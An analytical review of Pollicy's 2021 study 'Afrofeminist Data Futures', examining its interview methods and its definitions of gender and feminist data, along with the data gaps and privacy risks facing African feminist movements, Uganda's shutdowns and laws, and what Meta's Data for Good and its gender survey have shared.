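# Afrofeminist Data Futures: Pollicy's study of African feminist movements and data

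## The project, its method and its definitions of data

*Afrofeminist Data Futures* is a study of how feminist movements in sub-Saharan Africa collect, share and use data, and of what technology companies could do to help. Neema Iyer, Chenai Chair and Garnett Achieng (2021) wrote it for Pollicy, and it appeared in March 2021. According to the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), Pollicy is a feminist collective of technologists, data scientists, creatives and academics headquartered in Kampala, Uganda. Pollicy began in 2016 by working on data literacy, and it says its work has since moved towards how people govern, use and resist data (Pollicy, 2026).

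Iyer and Achieng were researchers at Pollicy. Chair had written about privacy and data protection from a feminist standpoint in a project called My Data Rights. In *Shifting the Data Highway*, Pollicy describes the study as a collaboration with that project.

According to Pollicy's project page, the researchers wanted to learn how producing, sharing and using gender data could strengthen feminist movements in the region, and to turn the answer into advice for private technology companies on sharing "non-commercial datasets". These are data that a company releases for research or public benefit and does not sell. Facebook, which became Meta in October 2021, commissioned and supported the work.

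Governments often make policy and allocate money according to the data they collect, but their data on women's lives is poor. Iyer and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Data2X, an organisation that works on gender data, which found that national databases in 15 African countries had figures split by sex for only 52 percent of the indicators where gender matters. For LGBTQIA+ people and some forced migrants, even basic population estimates are often missing, which allows some governments to deny that these groups exist. Social media companies hold a great deal of information about their users. Iyer and colleagues treat that information as a possible way to fill part of the gap, and they set out to ask feminist organisers what they would need from it and what worried them about it.

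### How the researchers went about it

The team began by mapping feminist organisations across sub-Saharan Africa, identifying over 120 through their own contacts, an advisory board and online searches. They divided organisers into four types by size and form: individual activists, grassroots movements or collectives, small and medium civil society organisations with fewer than 20 staff, and larger regional bodies. They also grouped the work by field, from sexual and reproductive health to land rights and the environment. Alongside the mapping, they carried out a desk review of feminist theory, writing on decolonisation, and science and technology studies.

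The researchers then interviewed 20 "key stakeholders" in English, French and Portuguese. They asked how people obtained and used data, which types of data served feminist organising, and what privacy concerns came with it. Each question had follow-up prompts so that respondents could raise topics the researchers had not planned.

The team used the interview material to prepare four online focus groups, two in English and one each in French and Portuguese. The English groups were meant to include people who also work in local languages, particularly in West Africa and in East and Southern Africa. The questions now turned to remedies, and participants discussed which policies hindered the use of data, what technology companies might contribute, and how platform design affected how feminist organisations work with data. Chinonye Egbulem conducted the French sessions and Zenaida Machado the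 Portuguese ones. Afrofeminist Data Futures gives the project's overall reach as 20 countries.

An advisory board drawn from five feminist organisations, including Akina Mama wa Afrika and HOLAA!, commented on the design throughout the project. Its members also suggested interviewees and helped the team gain cooperation in different regions. Iyer and colleagues present the board as a way of acknowledging activists' expertise, but its role in recruitment also bears on how widely the results apply.

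### What the interviews can support

Iyer and colleagues call their approach "mixed-methods", but the fieldwork was qualitative. The study's percentages come from other organisations' research or from an earlier Pollicy survey of 3,306 women in five African countries. The 20 interviews and four focus groups produced accounts of experience, which can establish that a problem exists, how it comes about, and how the people who face it understand it. For example, a national survey would probably miss an organiser's explanation of why her group never analysed the data it had collected.

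The interviews and focus groups cannot show how common anything is. One of the study's stated aims was to determine "the extent of data use" among feminist movements, but 20 interviews are too few to do that for a region of this size. In a guest post on the site ICTworks, *The Afrofeminist Power Dynamics of Data Governance for African Women* (2021), Pollicy put the total number of participants at over 40 women, which is about two per country across 20 countries. If nobody took part twice, the focus groups had five or six members each. Comparisons between English-, French- and Portuguese-speaking Africa therefore rest on very few participants, since the French- and Portuguese-speaking regions had one group each.

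Recruitment narrowed the sample further, because people found through the researchers' and advisers' networks are likely to be better connected than the average organiser, and probably more used to talking about data. They also had to be online to join a focus group. Iyer and colleagues cite an estimate that only 28 percent of women in sub-Saharan Africa are connected to the internet, and one interviewee remarked that she and the others were privileged to be able to meet on an online platform. Their finding that every movement they spoke to uses social media is therefore true of the sample but weak evidence about groups that work mainly offline.

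The larger weakness is in the analysis. Under the heading "Data Management and Analysis", the authors write only that they stored transcripts and audio files securely and cleaned them. They do not describe how they coded the transcripts (sorted passages into themes) or whether a second person checked the coding. Yet the study's main results are lists of ten challenges and ten concerns, and the authors say that the challenges came from the interviews, the focus groups and their own "personal experiences". Readers cannot tell whether fifteen people raised a particular challenge or one did. The quotations carry labels such as "Interview Respondent", with no country or type of organisation. That is a sensible protection for, say, a trans activist in a hostile state, but it also means readers cannot tell whether several quotations come from the same person.

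The report puts over 120 organisations on the map, while the project page gives over 140. The difference may only reflect later additions, since the team planned to keep the list up to date. Both documents say the list is not comprehensive, so neither number is an estimate of how many feminist organisations the region has. The report also refers to seven key sectors of feminist organising but lists only six, and the French edition repeats the error. ICTworks described the participants as leaders of academic institutions and small businesses as well as movements and civil society groups, which does not quite match the four types of organiser in the report. These discrepancies do not invalidate the interviews, but they suggest that nobody checked the documents closely against one another, and they are a reason to rely more on what participants described than on the totals. The authors call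 the work "a first step", which is about right.

### Three kinds of data

The study defines data broadly, as distinct pieces of information stored as values of quantitative or qualitative variables, which a machine or a person can read. A recorded life story counts as well as a column of figures, but the data bundles that internet providers sell do not. The study separates three kinds of data, which an example from a focus group helps to tell apart. A participant explained that many telecom companies require customers to state their gender when they register a SIM card. When activists ask for figures broken down by gender, the companies reply that they do not have them.

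Sex-disaggregated data is data collected and presented separately for men and women. It can be used to answer "who" questions. For example, if a phone company agreed to publish a table showing six million subscribers registered as men and four million registered as women, an activist could use it to argue that women have less access to phones. She could not make that argument from a total of ten million.

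Gender data are sex-disaggregated data that also allow for the stereotypes and social factors that bias how data are made. Researchers who wanted gender data on phones would ask how the figure of four million came about. A husband may have registered the SIM card that his wife uses. A woman may share or borrow a handset because her family does not let her own one, which Iyer and colleagues list among the reasons women stay offline. The registration form has boxes only for male and female, so people who fit neither have had to choose one. The researchers would have to design the count to account for all this, for instance by asking who uses and controls each phone as well as whose name it is registered in. The corrected gap between men and women might be wider or narrower than in the company's table.

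Feminist data are gender data that researchers collect and analyse by feminist methods, treating participants as co-producers of knowledge. In the phone example, women who use the network, and women who cannot, would help decide what the study asks and what its results mean. They might care less about ownership than about who pays for airtime or who reads their messages. Feminist research, as the paper uses the term, also sets out to expose and challenge the causes of inequality, whereas the company's table only records a difference.

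Feminist data thus differs from gender data mostly in how people made it. Two spreadsheets could hold identical figures and only one of them be feminist data. This has a consequence for the question Facebook paid to have answered, though Iyer and colleagues do not spell it out. A company can split its existing records by sex and release them, and with more effort it can look into the biases in those records. But it cannot turn a finished dataset into feminist data by publishing it, because the participants would have had to be involved from the beginning.

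Afrofeminist Data Futures does not use its own terms strictly. It carefully separates sex from gender, but then uses "gender-disaggregated data" to mean figures split into women and men. It also describes qualitative research by feminist organisations as gender data because the research was about gender, and does not examine whether that research accounted for bias. The distinctions are still worth keeping, since a request for "gender data" can otherwise mean anything from an extra column in a spreadsheet to a new piece of research.

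### Afrofeminism, data feminism and data justice

These definitions draw on three bodies of thought. *Afrofeminist Data Futures* takes its understanding of Afrofeminism from the Ugandan scholar Sylvia Tamale's book *Decolonization and Afro-Feminism* (2020). Afrofeminism is a branch of feminism that builds its own theories from the diversity of African experience and recovers the history of Black women's resistance to domination. Colonialism and imperialism are as central to its analysis as patriarchy. An Afrofeminist study of data therefore considers who owns the networks and where the information goes, as well as how women fare compared with men.

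Data feminism comes from the 2020 book of that name by two scholars in the United States, Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein. The book sets out seven principles for data work: examining how power operates, challenging it, valuing emotion and bodily experience as sources of knowledge, questioning binaries and hierarchies, drawing on many perspectives (pluralism), reading data in context, and showing the labour that went into them. *Data Feminism for AI* (Klein and D'Ignazio, 2024) restates these principles for artificial intelligence and suggests two possible additions. Iyer and colleagues cite pluralism as a reason for their choice of methods. If the fullest knowledge comes from combining many perspectives, with priority for local and experiential ones, then interviews with organisers are a proper source and not just a substitute for a survey. This is a fair defence of interviewing, but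 the study still lacks an account of how they analysed the interviews.

*Afrofeminist Data Futures* takes its definition of data justice from the scholar Linnet Taylor, who uses the term for fairness in how people are made visible, represented and treated through the data they produce. Her three pillars are visibility and invisibility, engagement with technology and the freedom to disengage from it, and protection against discrimination. Leslie, Briggs and colleagues (2022) note in *Data Justice Stories*, a collection of cases for the Alan Turing Institute, that the term arose in Anglo-European research institutions. They argue that activists around the world had been practising data justice long before academics named it.

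Iyer and colleagues draw on these sources for their central idea, an Afrofeminist data future in which women in Africa would enjoy privacy as a right and "full control over personal data and information online at all levels". They describe this as a form of data justice. They write that African women understand the need to engage with data and resist its mass collection by companies, states and others. They borrow D'Ignazio and Klein's phrase "paradox of exposure" to describe how being counted can bring a group recognition but also expose it to harm.

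Taken literally, full control is a very demanding standard. A company that publishes statistics drawn from its users' activity has already made a decision about their data without them. The definition leaves open whether full control extends to totals from which nobody could identify an individual. This matters because aggregated figures are what a company could most safely share.

### Editions, webinar and book chapter

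Pollicy issued the report in English, French and Portuguese. The French and Portuguese editions include a passage comparing today's digital firms to the chartered companies of the colonial period, such as the Imperial British East Africa Company. The English edition lacks this passage, but it was probably in an earlier English draft, because the English reference list still includes two works on digital and data colonialism that the passage cites and the English text does not.

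Pollicy scheduled a public webinar for 7 April 2021 to present the research. The announcement on ICTworks listed the speakers as all three authors, D'Ignazio and Klein, and Anwuli Okonjo of Through the Eyes of African Women, who had sat on the advisory board. Pollicy used the name again in July 2023 for an Afro-Feminist Data Futures Festival with 25 activists, legal scholars, academics and human rights defenders, which led to its *Afro Feminist Data Futures Manifesto* (2023).

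The work reached academic readers as chapter 20 of *Feminist AI*, a 21-chapter collection that Oxford University Press published in 2023. The book's editors came from a project that the University of Cambridge's Centre for Gender Studies ran with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The chapter keeps the study's definition of an Afrofeminist data future word for word, as quoted in Kimberlyn Harrison's review of the book. At first, only three chapters were free to read, and this was not one of them. By the time Ericka Johnson (2025) reviewed the book, all the chapters appeared to be available on the publisher's site.

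## How feminist movements use data and are affected by it

Most of the people Iyer and colleagues interviewed took "data" to mean statistics, usually from a ministry, a UN agency or a national survey. Much of what their own organisations gather is qualitative, such as personal stories and case studies. Interviewees felt that governments and funders value this material less because it gives them no number to quote and they doubt that it applies to anyone beyond the people who provided it. One respondent wanted more recognition for gathering and voicing information together, which she called "a very African way of collecting data".

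### What the movements collect

The movements also collect figures, of which Iyer and colleagues list four types: incidence and prevalence rates (how often something such as violence occurs, and how many people it affects), records of services and clinic intake, findings on what people know, think and do, and social media metrics. The movements use them to advocate, measure whether programmes work, influence policy, raise funds and assess needs. A group that runs a clinic, for example, could use the same intake forms to plan staffing, report to a funder and lobby the health ministry.

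Much of the software that the movements use is ordinary, such as Excel, Google Forms and WhatsApp, but they also use fieldwork survey tools such as KoboToolbox and statistical packages such as SPSS. The study does not record how many groups use each tool, so SPSS may be common or used by only one large organisation. Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram come first on the study's list, and all three belong to Meta. A movement may therefore depend on Meta for its meetings, its audience and its figures on how many people it reached.

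### Skills, language and access

Some groups collect answers on paper or by phone but go no further. One respondent said her organisation had raw data it had never managed to process because nobody there had research expertise. Language makes this harder, since software and published datasets are often available only in English or another Western language. A respondent who works with figures on Tanzania said the World Health Organization and UN Women never publish them in Swahili. People in Angola can search in Portuguese, but another respondent found that the results were nearly always Brazilian.

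Data that movements collect online also leaves out many women. Iyer and colleagues cite figures from GSMA, the association of mobile network operators, showing that women in sub-Saharan Africa were 37 percent less likely than men to use mobile internet in 2019. This gap ranged from 13 percent in South Africa to 48 percent in Uganda. According to GSMA's *The Mobile Gender Gap Report 2026* (2026), the regional gap was 26 percent in 2025, down from 36 percent in 2017. Even so, only 35 percent of women in the region used mobile internet in 2025, and the number who did not had risen from 211 million to 226 million, because the number of adult women grew by more than the number online.

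Across low- and middle-income countries, the main barriers to mobile internet use are the price of handsets and a lack of literacy and digital skills, according to GSMA's *810 million women still not using mobile internet* (2026). Taxes can add to the cost of getting online. *Uganda takes two steps forward, five steps back on digital rights* (Kisakye, 2026) lists Uganda's 12 percent tax on internet data, 18 percent value-added tax and 10 percent import duty on devices. The organisers in Pollicy's study knew that online work alone would leave out many of the women they wanted to reach, and said it had to be combined with offline methods.

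### Money and donor demands

Grassroots groups fund research and services from the same small budgets, so paying a data analyst may leave less for shelter, healthcare or counselling. One interviewee argued that the government should be producing the statistics anyway. Donors make the problem worse because they ask for large amounts of evidence before they will support a cause, but are reluctant to pay for research on its own. One respondent said they sent a donor a proposal on data collection for the trans community and were told it was not the donor's priority.

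Femin
ist movements and funders also disagree about what evidence is for. One interviewee said that a single woman's death from an unsafe abortion is already an issue for a feminist, who does not wait to learn how many others have died. A funder choosing between causes wants to know how many. Both positions are reasonable, but the movement has to adapt because it needs the grant. Interviewees also complained that grassroots groups had to register formally and acquire offices to qualify for money, and then spent their energy on administration.

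Official gender statistics are also underfunded. UN Women's *Annual Report 2025* cites a finding that gender data received only 13 percent of all funding for statistics in 2023.

### Data that do not exist, or come late

An interviewee who relied on the Multiple Indicator Cluster Survey, which UNICEF runs with national statistics offices, said she had to wait about four years for each round. The Demographic and Health Surveys came every five years. Her government also had to wait for donors because it could not afford its own surveys. A movement could not use surveys this infrequent to show what the first year of COVID-19 had done to women.

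For some groups, no data was available. An Angolan respondent who looked for material on women with disabilities found none, even from institutions that work on disability. Another interviewee had reviewed research on sexual assault at work and found the studies too weak to show that it was a problem. This makes activists' work harder, because officials can treat the lack of good studies as a sign that nothing is wrong.

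Data2X's figure of 52 percent for indicators split by sex across 15 African countries dates from 2019, but StopVAW's *Africa* (2025), a news item on a gender statistics forum in Abidjan, still quoted it in August 2025. The closest recent measure is global and covers only the UN's goal on gender equality. UN Women's *Progress on the Sustainable Development Goals* (2025) put the availability of data on that goal at 57.4 percent in 2025, up from 47.0 percent in 2022, and warned that funding cuts threatened data collection. The increase suggests that collection has improved in general, but it cannot show whether the figure for the 15 African countries has changed.

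A single percentage for missing gender data also combines two different problems. Wahabzada (2021), in *Improving Gender Data to Advance Gender Equality*, separated them for 25 countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Half of the indicators had figures by sex, 32 percent had no data at all, and 18 percent had data that nobody had published separately for women and men. Collecting the missing data takes new surveys, but separating existing data by sex may only require going back to the original records.

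### Data that others hold

Some telecom companies deny having gender figures from SIM registration, but one focus group participant insisted, "They do have it." She thought the companies had not put the information into a spreadsheet, had coded it badly or were not interested. Governments also often fail to break down their data by sex. According to a World Bank blog post, about 80 percent of countries have a recent figure for how much of the population is covered by social protection, such as pensions and cash benefits, but only 8 percent have one by sex.

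Other data holders deliberately withhold their data or make it hard to access. One group found that collecting its own data was quicker than asking the government. Civil society organisations also withhold data from one another because they compete for the same donors, and companies charge prices that only other large companies can afford. Academic journals also restrict access, even to research conducted in Africa. One academic admitted to downloading what she needed from illegal Russian sites, which she called "our Robin Hood".

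Governments sometimes publish a result without the method or dataset behind it, so activists can quote the result but cannot check it.

### Distrust of official figures

Several interviewees believed that governments and international bodies shape statistics to suit themselves. Iyer and colleagues describe one way this can happen, though they do not document a case. Police could announce a fall in sexual assault after making it harder to report, for instance by providing no victim support units or by sending women home when they complain of domestic violence. The count of reports would be accurate, but it would not show that fewer assaults had happened. An interviewee gave a similar example from education, where national data showed huge numbers of children entering school but did not track how many dropped out.

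Company data used to fill gaps would have the same weakness, because the number of harassment complaints a social network receives depends on how easy it is to complain and whether women expect an answer. Some participants also asked whether an institution with profit or geopolitical motives could produce ethical data at all, a question the report leaves open.

### Harm to the people who answer

Collecting data can hurt the people it is about. An interviewee who recorded cases of abuse said that she needed details but did not want to make a woman relive what had happened. She had to judge how much to ask each time, often online, where this was harder. Consent was another difficulty. A teenage girl might need contraception, but asking her guardian's permission to include her in a study could reveal that she was having sex.

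Men's control over women also affects who takes part in research. For a project on female genital mutilation, women in rural communities had to get permission from men before they could join a focus group. The women whose accounts matter most to such a study may be the ones whose husbands refuse, and later analysis can't make up for their absence. A male interviewer can also distort the answers, since a girl may not tell an adult man about her sexual experiences.

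Feminist organisations also have to store the data they gather securely. One respondent's group kept participants' names and contact details in locked cabinets. Other respondents relied on WhatsApp and Facebook during the pandemic, although they did not think them safe for sensitive work. "Our phones are listening," said one respondent, who monitored public debt and the state budget. The fear has some basis. Iyer and colleagues cite a 2019 *Wall Street Journal* investigation into allegations that Huawei employees had helped the governments of Uganda and Zambia intercept opponents' communications. Yet one interviewee said that funders often refuse to pay for digital security at feminist groups, even when they pay for it at organisations working on governance.

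### Data protection law and the SafeBoda case

In principle, the law should protect people from some of these risks. Iyer and colleagues count 28 of the African Union's 55 member states with a data protection law, and only 15 with an authority to enforce it. Their passage relies mainly on a June 2020 paper, and the count is now too low. Zimbabwe, for example, introduced a data protection framework in 2021.

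Uganda's data protection act could do little without enforcement. The country passed it in 2019 but had not set up a regulator by the time of the study. In early 2021, the government's information technology agency found that the transport company SafeBoda had disclosed customers' data to the US company CleverTap. The data included names, email addresses, telephone numbers, phone operating systems and whether the user was logged in. Women who booked rides had no practical way of knowing where their numbers went. Iyer and colleagues write that SafeBoda "sold" the data, but the headline of the newspaper article they cite uses "shared", and the findings they list describe disclosure.

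Uganda now has a Personal Data Protection Office. The *Uganda Universal Periodic Review* (2026), a joint report by the Association for Progressive Communications and two other groups for the UN's review of the country's human rights, says the office has made some progress on enforcement. But according to Kisakye, the report also finds that enforcement is still limited and that the office does not have enough power to fine offenders or compensate the people affected.

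The authorities have also used the act against a critic. According to the *Submission to the United Nations Universal Periodic Review of Uganda* (2026), by the Committee to Protect Journalists, Amnesty International and four other bodies, police arrested the election monitor Sarah Bireete on 30 December 2025. Prosecutors charged her with unlawfully disclosing personal data, and she spent a month in detention, which kept her from monitoring the January election. Activist groups that hold other people's information therefore have reason to worry both that data protection law may be too weak to restrain companies and that a hostile government may use it against them.

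### The paradox of exposure

One interviewee, speaking for a trans movement in a country the study does not name, said "we need this data" for the community's members to be "enumerated or counted or be accepted in society".

A credible estimate of the number of trans people makes it harder for a government to deny that they exist. Clinics can use it to predict how many patients to expect, and activists can show it to donors who ask for evidence. This respondent also valued it, apart from any policy, as an acknowledgement that trans people exist.

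Counting trans people can put them at risk. An organisation has to find and question them, and it will often keep names or phone numbers for a while to avoid counting someone twice or to offer help later. Anyone who steals or seizes those records has a list of trans people. Uganda's Anti-Homosexuality Act of 2023 provides for life imprisonment for consensual same-sex conduct. CPJ and its partners report that people claiming to be from a government ministry raided the offices of Sexual Minorities Uganda in 2022, and that police have failed to investigate repeated break-ins at organisations serving LGBTIQ+ people. In November 2023, a blackmailer on Facebook threatened to post an activist's name and home address unless the activist paid about 267 dollars. When the activist refused, the blackmailer posted them, and violent threats followed.

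Deleting names from data about LGBT people helps protect them, but if a survey counts only nine in a small town, neighbours or police may still be able to work out who they are. A national estimate of 5,000 identifies nobody, but a health worker needs the local figure to decide where to open a clinic. Publishing can also be dangerous. Uganda's Anti-Homosexuality Act punishes "promotion of homosexuality" with up to 20 years in prison, so a group that released a sympathetic survey would have good reason to fear prosecution.

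Records can also be shared far beyond the people who made them. A ProPublica story that Techdirt republished in July 2026 describes how the United States made health aid to African countries conditional on access to citizens' health data. Uganda agreed in December 2025, with more than a billion dollars at stake. A patient who had given her details to a clinic years earlier could hardly have foreseen this.

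Whether counting a group is worth the risk depends largely on who will act on the result. A willing health ministry can use an estimate to provide services. Where the government wants to punish the group, most of the benefit has to come from elsewhere, such as foreign donors, courts or the UN. It may then be safer to record abuses than to survey the group. CPJ and its partners told the UN of 55 documented arrests and 254 evictions under Uganda's act. Those figures show the harm but reveal less than a survey of the community would, because the police and landlords already know whom they arrested or evicted.

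Iyer and colleagues do not examine this choice in detail. They mention the paradox of exposure in their background chapter and quote the trans respondent in a later one, but do not connect the two.

### Violence and hidden restrictions on social media

For some movements, social media was the safest place to meet. One respondent explained that the authorities in Angola disapprove of gatherings to discuss social and political issues, so organisers met online and found their audience there. Other respondents said they had first learned about feminism on the internet, or had discovered there that they were not the only feminists around.

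This access also exposes women to abuse. Pollicy's 2020 study, *Alternate Realities, Alternate Internets*, found that 28 percent of the women it interviewed in five countries had experienced some form of online gender-based violence. Of those, 14.5 percent deleted or deactivated an account and 12.3 percent stopped using the service. Few reported the perpetrator to the platform. Among respondents, 95 percent in Uganda and 86 percent in Senegal did not know of any law or policy that protected them online. More recently, CPJ and its partners reported that one in three women in Uganda experience online abuse. Because this figure covers only Uganda, comparing it with the five-country figure does not show a rise since 2020.

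When women leave a platform because of abuse, they disappear from its data. A researcher who used posts or account figures to study women's lives would learn least about those driven away by harassment. One focus group participant doubted that technology companies should collect data for Black and brown women at all, because she saw the companies as part of the systems that oppress these women.

Interviewees were also concerned about shadowbanning, in which a platform limits who sees a user's posts without telling the user. Iyer and colleagues write that it often affects sex workers, queer people and posts about sexual violence or women's pleasure, but their evidence is thin. Their example is YouTube blocking a live discussion of online violence, which it did openly. Users who suspect shadowbanning usually have no evidence beyond a fall in views, which could have other causes. If a platform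 does quietly limit a group's posts, the group's reach figures become misleading, and it may conclude that its audience has lost interest.

### When the government cuts the connection

A movement can quickly lose access to a platform altogether when a government blocks it. Uganda's government shut down the internet around the January 2021 election, for four days according to Access Now's *KeepItOn Open letter to ACHPR Special Rapporteur on FoE and ATI* (2025). It later restored the other platforms but not Facebook, which was still blocked in January 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *Uganda* (2026).

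Pollicy's report came out two months after Uganda's block on Facebook began, but Iyer and colleagues do not mention the block. They may have finished their interviews before it started. The omission matters because they treat Facebook's data as a possible way to fill gaps in official statistics. Some Ugandans still get round the block, as the blackmail case shows, but they are unlikely to be typical of Ugandan women, most of whom were probably not on Facebook even before it.

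On 13 January 2026, two days before the general election, the communications regulator ordered operators to suspend public internet access. Human Rights Watch reports that the order covered social media, web browsing, email and messaging, and exempted only a short list of essential services such as hospital and banking systems. It also stopped the sale of SIM cards. The day before, the government had ordered at least ten non-governmental organisations to stop operating. The shutdown lasted almost five days according to Ainembabazi's *Uganda and Zimbabwe’s Fourth-Cycle UPRs Must Turn Digital Progress into Stronger Rights*, but about a week if, as CPJ and its partners write, service returned five days after the vote. A group that kept its contacts in WhatsApp and its records in Google Sheets would have had trouble reaching either during the election.

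## What the report asks of technology companies, and what Meta has shared

*Afrofeminist Data Futures* ends with eight recommendations, five for the short term and three for the long term. Iyer and colleagues say these came from the activists and movements they spoke to. About half call for action by technology companies, and very little of that action involves sharing data.

### The eight recommendations

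Iyer and colleagues first recommend that governments set up independent, non-partisan data centres that answer to citizens and publish open, verifiable and replicable data in accessible formats. An activist who doubted a reported fall in sexual assault could then get the records and the method and check the figure herself. Women would help design the centres so that poor or disabled women were not shut out. But several interviewees accused these same governments of manipulating statistics, and Iyer and colleagues do not explain what would keep the centres independent.

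The second recommendation is that the movements themselves pool their data, agree on common indicators and govern the collection together. One respondent complained that feminist organisations offer similar services and hold similar webinars but do not share information. The movements need common indicators because two shelters that define assault differently cannot add their figures together. Pooling also creates a risk, which the report does not discuss, that anyone who broke into a shared database would get every group's records.

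Iyer and colleagues recommend that funders, partners and technology companies pay for data training open to many groups, because if an organisation trains only one employee, it often loses the knowledge when she leaves. They name Code for Africa's WanaData and Data Science Nigeria as programmes that have made progress. They also recommend funding feminist research, but do not say who should provide the money.

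*Afrofeminist Data Futures* makes more recommendations to social media platforms than to any other group. To build trust, it asks them to listen to feminists, hire them, help movements understand platform practices that hold back their work, and consider business models that allow "co-ownership of knowledge". The report does not define co-ownership. It could mean giving a movement a copy of the data from its own page, a veto over research that uses the data, or a share of the revenue, and a company would find the first much easier to accept than the last. The report also asks platforms to employ moderators who understand local languages and cultures and to make abuse reporting more effective, and it asks governments for police training and better data protection.

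*Afrofeminist Data Futures* also asks platforms to let movements archive their pages and make the archives available for research. One interviewee wanted this so that the history of African feminist movements would survive. Each movement would curate its own archive, but its page also holds comments from other people. For example, a woman who wrote about her abortion under a post years ago has not agreed to have her comment included in a research collection.

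The last recommendation, on feminist data governance, is not clearly addressed to anyone. Iyer and colleagues ask that governance take account of the unequal power between people who provide data and those who collect it. They cite Helen Nissenbaum's view that technologists should consider whether data flows distribute burdens and benefits fairly, and not just adjust their consent forms. The principle is sensible, but the recommendation includes no specific actions.

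### Little advice on sharing datasets

The project was meant to produce advice for private companies on how to share non-commercial datasets, but its recommendations offer little detail on this. They include hiring feminists and improving moderation of African languages at Facebook, but they don't specify which datasets to release first, who should have access, how detailed the data should be or whose consent to seek. The clearest standard for sharing is the one for public data centres. A company could adopt it too, but full verification may require individual records, and records of people's locations or messages are much harder to release safely than school enrolment totals.

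Iyer and colleagues could have drawn better recommendations from their own background chapter. There they explain that companies keep changing the conditions for using their APIs, the interfaces through which a researcher's software requests data. Many APIs supply data only in real time, so researchers can't go back to study a past event. Small organisations lack the skills to analyse large datasets, and companies may have collected the data unethically. Iyer and colleagues could have asked Facebook to keep its access terms stable for a fixed period, open its historical data, publish simple tables for groups without analysts, and seek consent for research use, but none of these requests is among their eight recommendations.

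The participants may have cared more about how platforms treated them than about datasets. One interviewee, sceptical of surveys by social media platforms and Google, said, "I always just press skip". If many women do the same, a company that wants good survey data has to win their trust first.

### What Facebook offered in 2020 and 2021

Facebook was already releasing data through a programme called Data for Good. Iyer and colleagues list population density maps and demographic data for nearly every country, a survey of businesses in 97 countries, and maps of electricity grids in six African countries, all free to download. A group planning a clinic could use the population maps to estimate how many people lived nearby, but not how many of the women there had experienced violence.

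In March 2020, a year before Pollicy's report, Facebook announced Project17, a programme to support the UN's Sustainable Development Goals through partnerships, with gender equality as its first subject. In *Helping to Close the Gender Data Gap*, Levine promised to split the data in some Data for Good products by gender, beginning with the displacement maps that Facebook shared with humanitarian agencies. These maps use aggregated data from Facebook users who have opted in to location history to estimate where people go after a disaster. After a fire in Australia, one map estimated that 0.57 percent of an area's population was in Victoria on 1 January 2020 (0.25 percent women and 0.32 percent men).

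In Pollicy's terms this is sex-disaggregated data, not gender data. A relief agency could use it to plan shelters, but could not tell from it whether fewer women had fled or fewer had a phone with Facebook and location history switched on. The second explanation would be hard to rule out in Uganda, where the gender gap in mobile internet use is wide.

Facebook also commissioned and published *Building alliances for gender equality* (Cookson, Zulver and colleagues, 2020), a report by the feminist research consultancy Ladysmith. It identified subjects on which technology companies might help fill gaps, including migration caused by climate change, how money is shared within families, and how far women travel to rural clinics. According to Levine, the report suggested that companies put their data scientists to work on existing data, share some datasets with identifying details removed, and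 build tools for researchers. These suggestions are more direct about what companies should share than most of Pollicy's recommendations. Iyer and colleagues cite the Ladysmith report but do not develop its suggestions.

Tara Cookson, Ladysmith's director, also said that several joint projects had stalled because a gender organisation asked a technology company to open its data completely (Rogers, 2020, *Facebook announces gender data plans, nudges tech companies to follow suit*, on the development news site Devex). She thought companies needed to explain much better what data they held and how far they could protect people's privacy, because gender organisations often did not know on what terms a company could responsibly share data.

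### The Survey on Gender Equality at Home

Project17 also produced a large survey, which Facebook developed with the World Bank, UNICEF, UN Women, CARE, Ladysmith and the data coalition Equal Measures 2030. *Gender data for good* (Cookson and Carlitz, 2025) later used it as a case study. Advertisements on the platform invited users, in 80 languages, to answer questions about topics such as household decisions, the division of time and money, and beliefs about men's and women's roles. The first round, in July 2020, drew 461,748 respondents in 208 countries, territories and islands. The second, in August 2021, drew about 96,000 respondents in 200 countries, territories and islands.

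Few other surveys could have reached so many people during the pandemic, when interviewers could not easily visit homes. But the respondents were all Facebook users, and Facebook's staff calibrated the estimates to the online population. The results could not represent women in general in sub-Saharan Africa, where most women were offline. The survey also did not produce feminist data in Pollicy's sense, because gender specialists, rather than the women who answered the questions, helped to write them.

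The results came out as written reports, a public dashboard with country-level figures, and microdata (the individual answers), which researchers could request. The dashboard merged answers such as "agree" and "strongly agree". To get the microdata, Cookson and Carlitz had to sign nondisclosure and data licence agreements and install special software that came with a 42-page "quick start guide". Even then, they received a cleaned version, not the raw data. Some researchers do not seem to have known that the microdata was available. One article states that privacy rules had limited its analysis to country-level figures.

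Cookson and Carlitz searched for uses of the survey between February and September 2024. They found 14 research articles. Only three used the microdata, and members of the partner organisations had written two of those. Advocates made more use of the survey. Eight reports and two working papers from development or humanitarian organisations cited it, and various publications used it to show how the pandemic had affected women and to call for policy changes. Cookson and Carlitz found no case where the survey had shaped a specific policy or programme.

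They suspect that the access procedure put academics off, but they do not know what other applicants went through. The questionnaire may have mattered as much. Each partner had its own priorities, so the survey covered many subjects with only a few questions on each. Advocates could use the answers to show that a problem existed, but researchers had little to help them explain it. They also searched only in English and could not detect most use inside organisations, so the true number of users is probably higher.

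Both authors disclose that they worked on the survey as paid consultants until 2021 and that they honour a nondisclosure agreement with Facebook in the article. Their work on the survey gave them knowledge an outsider would not have, but readers cannot know what they left out because of the agreement. The low figures for academic use are still fairly convincing, since people who helped make the survey had little reason to understate its success. Their more favourable conclusion, that the partners learned a lot from working together, is harder to check because it rests largely on their own experience.

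### How protecting small groups removes them

Meta withheld survey results for categories with too few respondents, because someone might have been able to identify them. This can hide the groups that movements most want to count. For example, if 600 people in one district answered a survey and the company withheld any category with fewer than ten people, a group with nine respondents would be missing from the results.

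| Hypothetical district | Respondents | Feel unsafe at home |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 290 | 95 |
| Men | 303 | 79 |
| Another gender | 7 | 6 |
| Total | 600 | 180 |

If the company published the whole table, a neighbour who knew one of the seven people in the third row could be fairly sure that this person felt unsafe at home, and perhaps also that they had told a survey they were neither a man nor a woman. Deleting that row is not enough, because anyone can subtract the women and men from the totals and recover the seven and the six. The company also has to hide the totals or another row, or combine categories. If it counts the seven people as women, the table shows 297 women and no longer records the minority.

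The company could instead combine districts. Twenty districts with seven such respondents each would give 140 people, enough to publish a national figure under this rule, but that figure would not show differences between districts. The company could also recruit more respondents from the minority to meet the threshold, but in a country that imprisons people for same-sex relationships, advertisements aimed at LGBT users would create a new risk.

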